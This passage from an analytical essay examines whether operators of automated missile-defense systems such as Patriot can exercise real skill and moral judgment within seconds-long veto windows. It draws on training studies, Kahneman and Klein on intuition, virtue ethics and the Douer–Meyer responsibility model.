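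With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other for basic data. By the late stage, they identified about as many critical tracks without it. So the display mainly helped skilled people understand the situation correctly sooner, which is valuable when time is short. The experiment couldn't show which part of the display was responsible. The officers thought the list of evidence was most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, which an operator with five seconds doesn't have.

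TADMUS researchers also tested training. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analyzes an experiment with six five-person teams of students at the Naval Postgraduate School. Every team fought two simulated battles at the start and two at the end. In between, two teams learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to offer help and information before anyone asked. Two others learned the same techniques, and their tactical action officers also practiced telling the team at regular intervals how they saw the situation. The last two teams served as a comparison.

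Green concluded that the training had significantly changed how well the teams performed. However, the more stressful scenarios had no clear effect on performance, so we don't know whether the training protected teams against stress or made them better teams in general. The result is also fairly fragile because each group had only two teams. But the techniques address a weakness seen on the Gettysburg, where people who doubted the target failed to get through to those in charge. A crew that had practiced speaking up might have done better.

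Other TADMUS studies had similar findings. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris report in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* that stress training, critical-thinking training and training for team leaders all improved performance. They considered practice with realistic simulated events crucial. Smith, a researcher at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, wrote that the program demonstrated separate effects of training and of decision aids in its first seven years, then spent its last two testing them together.

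This is good evidence that air defense decisions take skill and that people can improve at them. It is weaker evidence about the shortest veto windows, because the teams had whole scenarios to talk, warn an aircraft and see how it responded, and the experiments didn't isolate decisions with a 14-second deadline.

### When a quick judgment deserves trust

Recognition only helps if the expert has learned the right patterns. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, spent several years working with Klein, who had documented its successes, to find out when intuition can be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person notices reliably predict what happens next, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear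 feedback to learn those regularities. Kahneman and Klein warned against relying on confidence, because people can feel sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

Air defense only partly meets the condition of regular cues. Physics makes the flight of ballistic missiles very regular, and an airliner can't fly at two and a half times the speed of sound. An operator can learn such cues and trust them. But vetoes matter most when the usual cues mislead, for example when a friendly jet has a broken transponder or interference produces a false missile track. These failures have many causes and may not look alike. The enemy may also disrupt the cues on purpose.

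Feedback is a bigger problem, because experience mostly teaches operators to leave the system alone, which can be the wrong lesson. Suppose again that one planned engagement in 200 targets a friendly aircraft. An operator who never vetoes is right 99.5 percent of the time, and would have to supervise about 2,000 planned engagements to encounter ten mistaken ones, more than most operators will ever see.

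A simulator can present ten mistaken engagements in an afternoon and show the right answer after each. That fixes the shortage of feedback, but it makes mistakes more common than they are in real operations. If half of the targets in training are friendly, operators may come to expect mistakes and stop shots at real missiles. Trainers could start with many wrong labels so that operators learn to recognize them, then move on to long runs of correct labels with an occasional wrong one.

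After a real encounter, a crew may never learn whether its decision was right. In the experiment that Green analyzed, the designers deliberately didn't tell teams how their decisions had turned out. They considered this realistic because many actual encounters end with the other side's intentions still unknown. An instructor can still comment on how a crew reached its decision, such as whether anybody checked the altitude. McCarthy and colleagues describe this kind of feedback as a key factor in learning teamwork.

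Crews that fight drones have better conditions for learning. When hundreds of drones arrive in a night, a gun crew may see more real targets in a week than a Patriot crew sees in years, and it usually finds out within seconds whether it hit. This gives the crew excellent feedback on shooting but much poorer feedback on identification, because it may never learn that a drone it shot down was friendly unless someone tells it.

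Operators can also practice on friendly air traffic, without waiting for an attack. An operator near an airfield can guess what each aircraft will do next and find out within minutes whether it landed, turned away or flew on. That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions quite well. Operators learn this way what friendly aircraft look like on the display. To recognize one with the wrong label, they also need to know what real missiles look like, and most crews depend on simulators for that.

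Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be experts at some parts of their job and not at others. A missile operator could have excellent intuition about whether a ballistic missile will hit the base and very poor intuition about whether an apparent missile is a jet, and feel equally confident about both.

### Drills that leave crews brittle

Hawley doubts that most Patriot crews acquire the expertise their role assumes. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because the crew can intervene but doesn't know when it should, so the software's decisions always stand. The Pentagon has long required "positive human control" over these systems without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

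The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticized Patriot training for its emphasis on "rote drills". Trainers had assessed crews mainly on whether they followed procedures correctly. Hawley argues that such training makes people as brittle as the software in unusual situations. This weakness is especially serious in a supervisor, because a crew that fails in the same situations as the software adds very little protection.

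Simulators rarely make up for this, because the extreme cases are the hardest to simulate. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite three reasons from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Even when they can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will respond. And once they add a strange event to the program, crews practice it until it becomes routine. A crew that has rehearsed the loss of the Tornado many times will probably be suspicious the next time the system labels something an anti-radiation missile but it flies like a jet, yet the same crew may still mistake interference for a ballistic missile.

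For the same reason, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include surprises. Hawley and colleagues warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and start to game it. Trainers therefore have to keep inventing new scenarios.

Automation can also hide the cues that recognition depends on. Hawley and colleagues summarize Klein's warning that "smart" technology can filter out information that experts need to use their expertise, keep novices from seeing enough to become experts, and get people used to waiting passively for the machine's answer. An operator who has only seen a symbol labeled "cruise missile" may never learn how a cruise missile's track differs from a jet's. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether operators should first learn the job on a less automated system, but they leave the answer to future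 experiments.

American crews also had little time to learn more than drills. Hawley and colleagues estimated that an officer could qualify to control a Patriot battery's fire after about eight months, half of it in a course and half on the job. An enlisted assistant needed about nine months, but more than half of the initial course dealt with maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months to reach the equivalent position, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40.

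At 40 hours a week, eight months comes to about 1,400 hours. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that entry-level expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of missile crews, and they don't claim that the Israelis have found the right length. The comparison between the two groups also leaves out how many mistakes their graduates make, so it can't show that longer training prevents mistakes. The Israelis do address skill decay directly by giving qualified operators regular hands-on exams and automatically taking anyone who fails off alert duty.

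### What changed after 2003

Hawley credits the Army with several improvements after the shootdowns, most importantly accepting that Patriot is sometimes wrong. The Army also increased oversight of engagement decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to training, and now teaches operators how to query the system to check its labels.

Patriot also received a new control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, Patriot doesn't engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Crews had tried to achieve this by putting launchers on standby, but an order to ready the launchers could then fire a missile. Weapon Safe removes that risk. It improved the veto, but to use it well, an operator still has to be able to recognize when a track is mislabeled.

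Hawley's list of what remained undone by 2017 is longer. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and most of its changes were additions to old courses. It also kept moving people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In interviews that Hawley and Mares report, specialists often compared the basic qualification for Patriot crews to a learner's permit. A unit preparing to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed its training events but missed its performance objectives.

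Hawley's team also tested a different kind of training with members of an operational Patriot unit. It was based on deliberate practice, in which an expert watches trainees closely, explains their mistakes and has them try again. Armed Forces Journal reports that the results were positive and that units could later obtain the additional training equipment. However, the Army did little to adopt the coaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The article gives no figures for the improvement, so it is hard to say how much benefit the Army missed.

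Hawley is not a neutral judge of whether the Army should have followed his team's advice. But he had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, and others agreed with his main point. The Army's own investigators considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, concluded from a later test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. This evidence does not show what training is like in 2026.

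### What Patriot crews told researchers

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by failure to understand and combine critical information, with 5.6. Track identification averaged only 3.8 and automation bias 3.0.

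The low rank for automation bias is surprising after 2003. Most soldiers said the Army's constant warnings had taught them not to simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. The warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that people recognize the danger better as they learn more about the system, which would mean that the crews most at risk are the least likely to recognize it. The groups were too small to test this idea.

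Drzymala and colleagues drew on the interviews and earlier research to identify six skills that a good supervisor needs: working as a crew, making decisions, interpreting data, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. Vigilance was hard to teach at home because crews rarely monitor a display for long until they deploy, when they typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time. The researchers add that vigilance may decline over time, leaving soldiers more reliant on the automation.

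But soldiers also said they had learned much of what they knew about the system by studying it on their own, especially on deployment, when they had the time and the equipment. So soldiers who want to learn can use the quiet hours of a long watch to build some of the knowledge that a good veto depends on.

These are soldiers' opinions about skill, and Drzymala and colleagues did not test how well anyone performed. They recommended developing standard measures because existing evaluations often looked only at outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided fratricide. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025), an article about military education in general, also notes that few quantitative measures of decision-making under uncertainty exist so far.

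### Testing a trainer for judgment

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program that the U.S. Army Research Institute built to teach the judgment that drills leave out. Soldiers see still radar pictures with data about each track, choose or rank possible actions, and select the facts that influenced their decision. The program compares their answers with the consensus of four Patriot specialists and explains the specialists' reasoning. It doesn't reproduce Patriot's switches or reveal anything classified.

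Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried it, for a little over two hours on average. More than half had been in their current assignment for six months or less. Before the soldiers started, Graves and colleagues asked them about their earlier training. Only six of the 20 said it had always prepared them to counter wrong classifications, and three said it never had. These answers support Hawley's complaint, because Patriot units had shot down two friendly aircraft after such errors more than a decade earlier.

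The soldiers' average score was 76 percent on the easiest module, 64 percent on the next and between 42 and 53 percent on the three advanced ones. Because the modules got harder, we can't tell from the falling scores whether anyone was learning.

After the training, Graves and colleagues asked the soldiers to rate their present skills in 11 areas from 0 to 7, and to rate the same skills as they remembered them from before the training. Present ratings were higher than remembered ones in all 11 areas, and significantly higher in six. The largest effect was for setting priorities, where the rating rose from 3.9 to 4.9. Its partial eta squared was 0.34, which means that the change accounted for about a third of the variation that remained after allowing for lasting differences between soldiers. The values for the other five significant effects ranged from 0.23 to 0.30.

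Skill at countering wrong classifications, which matters most for a veto, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The six significant results are also less reliable than they look, because making 11 comparisons raises the odds that some will reach significance by chance. None would pass a strict correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold by 11.

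The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just finished a course can easily underestimate what they knew before it. No commissioned officers took part, although they usually decide whether to fire. The designers put accuracy ahead of speed and left the time off the radar pictures, so even a large improvement would show only that soldiers could make better decisions at their own pace.

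Perhaps the most revealing result is that the specialists' views varied in every scenario, which is why Graves and colleagues scored soldiers against a consensus instead of a single correct answer. Some soldiers disputed the consensus, partly because their units had different procedures. Kahneman and Klein's condition of clear feedback is hard to meet if specialists can't agree on the right decision even with plenty of time. Clear feedback is easier to give on identifying an aircraft, because it either was or wasn't friendly, and a trainer who wrote the scenario knows which.

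### Which skills a watch keeps alive

Neither the interviews nor the Fort Bragg trial included a retest after a break, so they can't show how fast these skills fade. Experiments on other tasks give a rough idea. Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed many of them in 1998 and found that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice. The loss was greater on mental tasks than physical ones, and greater on tasks that depend on accuracy than on those that depend on speed. An operator's ability to press the right button should therefore outlast the ability to tell when to press it. This pattern fits the airline pilots who still flew well by hand but struggled to navigate without the computer.

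Managing modes is mostly preparation, but it can determine what happens in the last seconds. The director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 knew the procedure but misjudged its effect. Some soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed dismissed the problem of losing track of the mode because training covers it. Others took it more seriously because it can lead a crew to shoot at friendly forces. A routine watch gives crews practice in changing settings, but not necessarily in predicting how a setting will affect an engagement.

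Reviewing past engagements is the easiest skill to practice, because it has no deadline. It can also give crews feedback they don't get on watch. Hawley recommends that missile units learn from nuclear submarines, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews work reliably in dangerous conditions. Hawley and colleagues note that such organizations study their near misses as signs that something is wrong. A Patriot crew that has not fired all year could study another unit's wrong labels in the same way.

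In the table, the entries on decay are mostly inferences from Arthur's review and the soldiers' interviews, not measurements of missile crews.

| Skill | Does a five-second veto use it? | Does a routine watch exercise it? | Does it decay? | Can training build it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | Yes, because the operator has to be alert already | Yes, for hours at a time | Within a shift, and perhaps over a long deployment | Only with difficulty outside deployment |
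| Spotting a wrong classification | Yes, if the operator is to judge the track at all | Rarely, though friendly traffic offers some practice | Probably faster than physical skills | Probably, with varied surprises and good feedback, but the Patriot trainer didn't prove it |
| Executing the veto | Yes | Only if the crew runs drills | Probably slowly | Yes, with short, repeated drills |
| Managing modes | Usually not, because the crew sets the mode beforehand | Partly, when settings change | Probably, especially the understanding of what a setting does | Yes for the procedure, with more effort for its effects |
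| Reviewing afterwards | No | Only if someone organizes a review | Unknown | Yes, with an expert who can explain the mistakes |

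## Whether a decision made in seconds can be a moral judgment

An operator who notices that a reported missile is actually a jet has used a skill, but has not necessarily made a moral judgment. Some philosophers worry that soldiers who only supervise machines will become worse at moral judgments or never learn to make them. Others think that people do most of their moral thinking before the moment of decision, so a few seconds may be enough.

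### Practice and practical wisdom

The philosopher Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that automated weapons could leave soldiers worse at moral judgment. She starts from the ancient idea that nobody is born virtuous. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by imitating an honest person. Eventually they can work out for themselves whom to tell, when and how much. The ability to see what a situation calls for, known as practical wisdom, also comes from practice.

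Vallor holds that virtue requires moral skills and also using them reliably and for the right reasons. If machines take over the decisions on which soldiers practice, soldiers won't acquire these skills and so can't have the virtues. She would regret this even if the machines harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do. In her view, virtues such as restraint and honor separate soldiers from criminals and make it easier for former enemies to live in peace.

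Vallor argues that giving a person a veto doesn't solve the problem. Approving or stopping a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them, because the supervisor has little time to investigate and may be watching dozens of machines. She also argues that nobody is qualified to overrule a decision without having made many similar ones and learned from the mistakes. If a machine makes all the decisions, future supervisors will have no way to get that experience. Her example is software that counterattacks hackers, but the argument applies equally to a missile crew.

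Parts of the argument fit air defense poorly. Vallor writes, citing Human Rights Watch, that several existing systems give the operator only a fraction of a second to veto. That is true of systems that protect vehicles from rockets, but a warship's crew may have 14 seconds to a minute.

Automation also probably didn't take much moral practice away from air defenders. A naval gunner aiming at a dive bomber in the Second World War had little to weigh morally. Harder decisions, such as whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft, are rare with or without automation, as Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest.

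Vallor's preferred remedy would probably permit some automatic missile defense. She would limit automated weapons to situations where human judgment is "consistently and gravely inadequate", and have soldiers decide everywhere else. Stopping a supersonic missile seems to be one of those situations. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument and still want Patriot to fire automatically at ballistic missiles. Her argument is stronger against extending automatic fire to slow drones or to aircraft, where a crew often has time to decide.

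Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling in soldiers. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. The *TWCF Project Description*, an outline of research planned at the Australian National University, points out that the technologies are too new for a long-term study. It proposes to examine the theory philosophically and test the theory's factual claims with experiments in social psychology. The colonoscopy studies don't fill this gap because they counted growths and didn't measure moral judgment.

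More practice at killing might not improve soldiers' character. *A Taste of Armageddon*, a paper in the Journal of Military Ethics, weighs moral deskilling against moral injury, the lasting harm people can suffer from taking part in something they believe is wrong. The paper treats moral injury as a deterioration of character. If that is right, the decisions that teach one soldier restraint may damage another, and handing some of those decisions to a machine could protect character as well as weaken it. Shooting down unmanned missiles presumably carries little risk of moral injury, but it also gives soldiers little moral practice.

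### What a sudden act shows about a person

Vallor considers the objection that soldiers have always had to make snap judgments. She replies that they avoid constant disaster only because they bring a great deal of moral knowledge to those judgments. She describes virtue as the kind of expertise that lets people see the right course quickly, so she worries less about speed than about where soldiers will get that expertise.

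Aristotle suggests in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quick acts reveal character better than slow ones. He writes that it takes more courage to stay calm in a sudden alarm than in a danger one has foreseen. People can plan for a foreseen danger, but "sudden actions must be in accordance with one's state of character". On this view, a decision made in five seconds could reveal more about an operator's character than one that took an hour.

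Aristotle's point is harder to apply to a drilled crew, because he contrasts character with preparation and a missile crew is thoroughly prepared. In the same chapter he says professional soldiers can look brave because they have been through many false alarms and recognize them. A crew that calmly holds fire may likewise be showing experience rather than character. Aristotle is also writing about courage, which helps a person deal with fear. The crew that shot down the British Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. Holding fire in that belief would have taken courage, but courage would not have helped them recognize that the missile label was wrong.

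Aristotle counts acts done on the spur of the moment as voluntary but not chosen, because choice follows deliberation. A five-second veto would then be the operator's own act, open to praise or blame, but not a choice in Aristotle's full sense.

The British philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that people do most of their choosing before the moment of decision. Her essay *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, criticizes a view of morality in which a person looks over the facts like goods in a shop and then freely chooses. She thought that the way a person has learned to see other people matters more than the choice itself. She used the word "attention", borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil, to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

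Murdoch's main example is a woman, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* retells it, M finds her daughter-in-law rude and juvenile but hides her opinion. Later she suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, makes an effort to look again, and comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch considers this effort moral activity, even though M's outward behavior never changes. She thinks this kind of attention goes on all the time, so that "at crucial moments of choice most of the business of choosing is already over" (quoted in Mockingbird's *Iris Murdoch and the Freedom of Attention*).

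Suppose two operators get five seconds with the same doubtful track. One has spent quiet shifts following local airliners, thinking of each symbol on the display as a plane full of people. The other has treated the display as a game. Neither has time to deliberate, but the first is presumably more likely to hesitate. If so, the veto reflects moral judgment that the operator exercised over many months.

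But this kind of attention is hard to give through a radar display, where the operator sees a symbol and some numbers, whereas M knew her daughter-in-law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murdoch also neglects the social influences on character, such as stereotypes that people absorb without choosing to. Operators absorb threat briefings and stories of recent losses, as the crews on the Vincennes and in Tehran presumably had. If most of the choosing is over before the moment of decision, other people may have done much of it.

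### Virtue as a skill

Some philosophers treat virtue as a kind of skill, which would explain how people could exercise it quickly. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares a virtuous person to a pianist. A good pianist doesn't think about each note, but the playing is more than routine because the pianist understands why the piece should sound that way and keeps trying to improve. Annas expects a virtuous person to be able to explain what they did. Matt Stichter, who draws on psychological research into expertise, also thinks people build virtue through practice and feedback, but he doubts that experts must be able to give their reasons.

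If an operator vetoes a shot at a jet and can say only that the track "looked wrong", Stichter could still count the veto as expert judgment, while Annas would want a fuller explanation. An army has a practical reason to side with Annas, because an instructor can't easily tell an unexplained insight from a lucky guess.

Critics of comparing virtue to skill argue that virtue depends on what a person wants. Philippa Foot pointed out that deliberate mistakes count against a virtue such as honesty but not against a skill. A chess master who loses to a child on purpose is still a master. An operator might be excellent at spotting friendly aircraft but care only about avoiding an inquiry. For five seconds, that operator would act exactly like one who cared about the aircrew. The difference would show later, perhaps when reporting a near miss would be embarrassing.

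These arguments make it plausible that a fast veto can show a virtue, but not that it can form one. Aristotle says that character comes from exercising an activity, and compares this to athletes, who practice constantly. Operators get little such practice from vetoes, and build little tactical skill from them, because doubtful tracks are rare and feedback is poor. Each decision also lasts only seconds.

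Some of the learning can happen outside those seconds. An operator who nearly fired on a friendly aircraft may think about it for years, and on Murdoch's account this is moral work, just as M's reflections were. Vallor, who puts more weight on practice, thinks that reading about ethics can't produce moral skill by itself, and she doubts that simulators have enough "moral gravity" to produce real virtue. A near miss has plenty of it, so a crew that reviews one and asks what it noticed and feared is probably getting better moral practice than it would from a simulator or another quiet watch.

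Rebera and Wood (2025) are more optimistic, arguing that soldiers' virtues still play a crucial part in ethical decisions in modern war, as drone pilots in Ukraine have shown. This is a fair reply to the view that distance alone makes virtue irrelevant. But those pilots typically steer the drone themselves and watch the target through a camera, so they can notice a soldier trying to surrender, while a missile crew can't notice anything like that from a track.

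### How much there is to judge

A missile has no one aboard, so the decision whether to shoot one down matters morally mainly because the supposed missile could be a misidentified aircraft, wreckage could fall on people, and holding fire could let an attack through.

When a crew fires on the wrong aircraft, the moral fault often lies in how the crew came to be mistaken. Aristotle argues that people who don't know whom they are acting on act involuntarily, provided they regret it afterward. His example is Merope, a queen of Greek legend who mistook her son for an enemy. He says such people deserve pity and pardon unless they could have avoided their ignorance by taking care. By that standard, the Patriot lieutenant who believed the software's label has a good claim to pardon, while the air defense officer on the Vincennes has a weaker one because the correct altitude was on the display for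 minutes.

Operators can also be right by luck. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier who correctly takes someone for a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is helping that person. The charity also helps fighters, so the soldier's belief is true but poorly justified. An operator who vetoed a shot at an airliner for an equally weak reason would save the passengers without judging well.

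The comparison of the two possible errors is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the software has labeled a track as a cruise missile heading for a base, where it would kill about 10 people. The operator suspects that it is an airliner with 150 people aboard. If the operator counts only deaths and has to decide now, the shot is justified when

probability of a missile × 10 > probability of an airliner × 150

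Firing is therefore justified only if the track is at least 15 times as likely to be a missile as an airliner, a probability of about 94 percent. If the suspected aircraft is a fighter with a crew of two, 17 percent is enough. So an operator who is 80 percent sure that the track is a missile should veto the shot if the alternative is an airliner, but allow it if the alternative is the fighter.

The operator also has to take into account how often the software is right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a standard rule for this from signal detection theory, which deals with telling real targets from things that resemble them. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is

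threshold = (chance of a harmless track ÷ chance of a real target) × (cost of firing wrongly ÷ cost of wrongly holding fire)

The operator should fire if the evidence is more than a certain number of times as likely to come from a real target as from a harmless track. If one track in 200 with the missile label is really an airliner, that threshold is (0.005 ÷ 0.995) × 15, or about 0.075. The operator should therefore veto only if what they see is at least 13 times as likely to come from an airliner as from a missile. A steady climb along an air route would probably meet that standard. With the two-seat fighter, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to come from the friendly aircraft.

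Many people think it is worse to kill airline passengers than to fail to stop an enemy from killing the same number of people. Someone who gives the deaths they cause twice as much weight as the deaths they fail to prevent would veto on evidence half as strong, about 7 to 1. Others reject such calculations altogether. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, ruling that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

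A veto can be right even when the target's label is correct. If a missile is going to land in empty desert, but wreckage from intercepting it over a village would kill one person on average, the crew should hold fire.

Nobody can work all this out in five seconds. But an operator can act on weights that someone else, usually a commander, settled earlier, and use the five seconds to judge whether the track is an airliner. The operator's own task is then mostly factual, even though the decision as a whole is a grave moral one. The operator has to make a new moral judgment when nobody anticipated the situation, and those situations are also the hardest to judge quickly.

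### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer developed their model to measure how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the automation. It deals with causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on what happens, which is different from moral blame. They measure uncertainty with entropy, written H and counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The human share is

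share = H(outcome, once the automation's variables are known) ÷ H(outcome)

If knowing what the automation did lets an observer predict every outcome, the person contributed nothing and the share is 0. If that knowledge doesn't help at all, the share is 1. For a weapon that classifies tracks and leaves the final decision to an operator, Douer and Meyer simplify the formula to

share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

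where Y is the software's classification and Z is whether the system engages the track.

Now suppose an operator almost never vetoes. The software labels half of 1,000 tracks as hostile and plans to fire on those 500. The operator stops five of the shots, or one in 100, and never orders fire on the other tracks. For an observer who knows the label is "hostile", the remaining uncertainty is that of a 1-in-100 event, or 0.081 bits. If the label is "not hostile", no uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 × 0.081 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.040 bits. Without the label, the chance of an engagement is 49.5 percent, so the entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. The operator's share is therefore about 4 percent.

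That seems a reasonable figure for someone who nearly always agrees with the software, but the measure behaves strangely when the details change.

| The operator's vetoes | Tracks labeled hostile | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One planned shot in 100 | 50% | 4% |
| Every mistaken shot (one in 200) and no others | 50% | 2% |
| One planned shot in 100 | 95% | 24% |
| One planned shot in 100 | 100% | 100% |

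The operator in the second row is perfect but has the lowest share. Someone who vetoed one shot in 100 at random would get a share of 4 percent, because the formula has no term for whether a veto was right. Douer and Meyer rule out random vetoes by assuming a rational operator, but a low share still doesn't show that an operator is useless, because a good supervisor should seldom change anything if mistakes are rare.

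The last two rows show the effect of a massed attack. When the software labels every track hostile, the label is the same for the tracks the system engaged and those it didn't, so the operator's few vetoes account for all of the difference. The full formula also includes the automation's other variables, such as its sensor readings, which could lower these figures but not raise them.

Douer and Meyer's own calculations concern how well the operator and the software can each tell targets from harmless objects. In their main example, the human share falls below 20 percent once the software is more than twice as good at this as the operator, and is close to zero once the software is three times as good. If the two are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop can be futile if the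 human has little to add.

One of their results bears directly on moral judgment. Even when the software is three times as good, the operator's share can rise from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if the operator's threshold for firing differs from the software's by a factor of more than ten. The thresholds may differ because they reflect different values placed on the outcomes. In the earlier example, the threshold for the airliner was 75 times as high as for the fighter. If the software treated all friendly aircraft like fighters, an operator who cared about the passengers would have good reason to overrule it, despite being worse at reading tracks.

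Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time. They find that operators in the loop and on the loop can have the same share of responsibility, because both use the same information to decide between firing and stopping. But if the operator freezes, a system that needs approval holds fire, while one that needs a veto to stop it fires. The model also assumes that conditions stay the same, and that the operator knows how good the software is and uses all the available information perfectly, which a hurried operator can't do. Since the share falls as the person gets worse at telling targets apart, the calculated figures are probably too high for a five-second veto.

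A share of 4 percent doesn't make someone 4 percent to blame. An operator who studies every track and rightly agrees with the software each time has a share of zero, but has still done the job and could have stopped any of the shots. Douer and Meyer worry more about the opposite mismatch, in which an army may hold operators fully responsible for outcomes they barely influenced. Other researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame when the system fails much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

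### Whether operators feel that they are acting

People may also feel less responsible when a machine does most of the work. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an event the sense of agency, and they often measure it through an illusion called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterward, they tend to judge the gap shorter if they pressed voluntarily than if something else moved their finger. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

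In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this method in a simulated aircraft supervision task with several levels of autopilot. As the automation did more, participants judged the gap between their action and its result to be longer and said they felt less in control. This is fairly direct evidence that automation can weaken the sense of agency in a task somewhat like an air defense operator's, although nobody's life was at stake.

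Orders seem to have a similar effect. Emilie Caspar and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who gave another participant a mild electric shock judged the gap to be longer when the experimenter had ordered the shock than when they had chosen it themselves. In similar experiments with military participants, published in 2020, Caspar's group found signs that working in a strict hierarchy reduces the sense of agency even when people choose freely. Trained officers had a stronger sense of agency than the others, and the researchers suggested that training might encourage it. But the study compared different people at one time, so those who became officers may have differed from the start.

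The illusion may not measure agency at all. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that people also judge the gap to be shorter when a machine causes the effect, which suggests that part of the illusion comes from seeing a cause and its effect, with or without an intention. Berberian's experiment doesn't depend entirely on the illusion, because participants also rated their own control directly.

These experiments apply better to an operator who approves a shot than to one who holds a veto. An operator approves by pressing a key, and researchers can ask how long the result seemed to take. An operator with a veto usually allows a shot by doing nothing, so there is no key press to measure from, and this method can't show whether the operator feels responsible for the shot. Researchers could instead ask operators after each engagement how responsible they felt, and check whether those who felt less responsible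 had also looked less carefully at the track.

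## Judgment exercised before the attack, and the rules that allow it

An operator may have no time to stop an automatic shot, but the person who switched on the automatic mode often had hours to decide. If five seconds are too few for judgment, commanders and crews could exercise most of it earlier, when they choose the mode, where the system may fire, which classes of target it may engage and how long the permission lasts.

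### What settings can do that a veto cannot

Suppose a battery guards an air base, 200 friendly flights a day pass through its sector, and it may fire automatically at anything it classifies as a cruise missile. The number of mistaken shots to expect is

expected mistaken shots = friendly flights while automatic fire is on × error rate

Patriot's error rate in 2003 was about one in 20,500 flights. Suppose a battery leaves automatic fire on around the clock for 30 days, and 6,000 friendly flights pass through its sector. At the 2003 rate, it can expect 0.29 mistaken shots, which means about a one-in-four chance of at least one. Now suppose the commander allows automatic fire only during alerts, which average two hours a day, and keeps most friendly aircraft out of the sector during them. If four flights a day still come through, the month's total is 120 and the expected number of mistaken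 shots falls to 0.006.

That is 50 times lower. The hypothetical operator who catches 80 percent of mistaken shots achieves only a fivefold reduction, and has to be alert on every occasion. A commander can use both safeguards. The drawback of the restriction is that the system waits for approval when a missile arrives between alerts, and an enemy who works out the pattern will attack then.

Settings also protect against different errors. A rule that permits automatic fire only at missiles fails if the software classifies an aircraft as a missile, as it did with the Tornado in 2003. A rule that forbids automatic fire along the route to a friendly airfield still protects a misclassified aircraft on that route, as long as the radar has its position right. Neither rule reliably protects against a false track like the one that led to the F/A-18 loss that April.

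### Meaningful human command

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 popularized from 2013. The phrase suggests that a person is present and paying attention when the weapon fires. Devitt proposed in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that people could instead authorize a system's actions beforehand. This would suit engagements too fast for a person to follow, and operations so slow that nobody could concentrate throughout.

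Devitt's "advance control directive" is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Commanders would deliberate, record what a weapon may do in a future situation, and take responsibility for it before anyone deploys the weapon.

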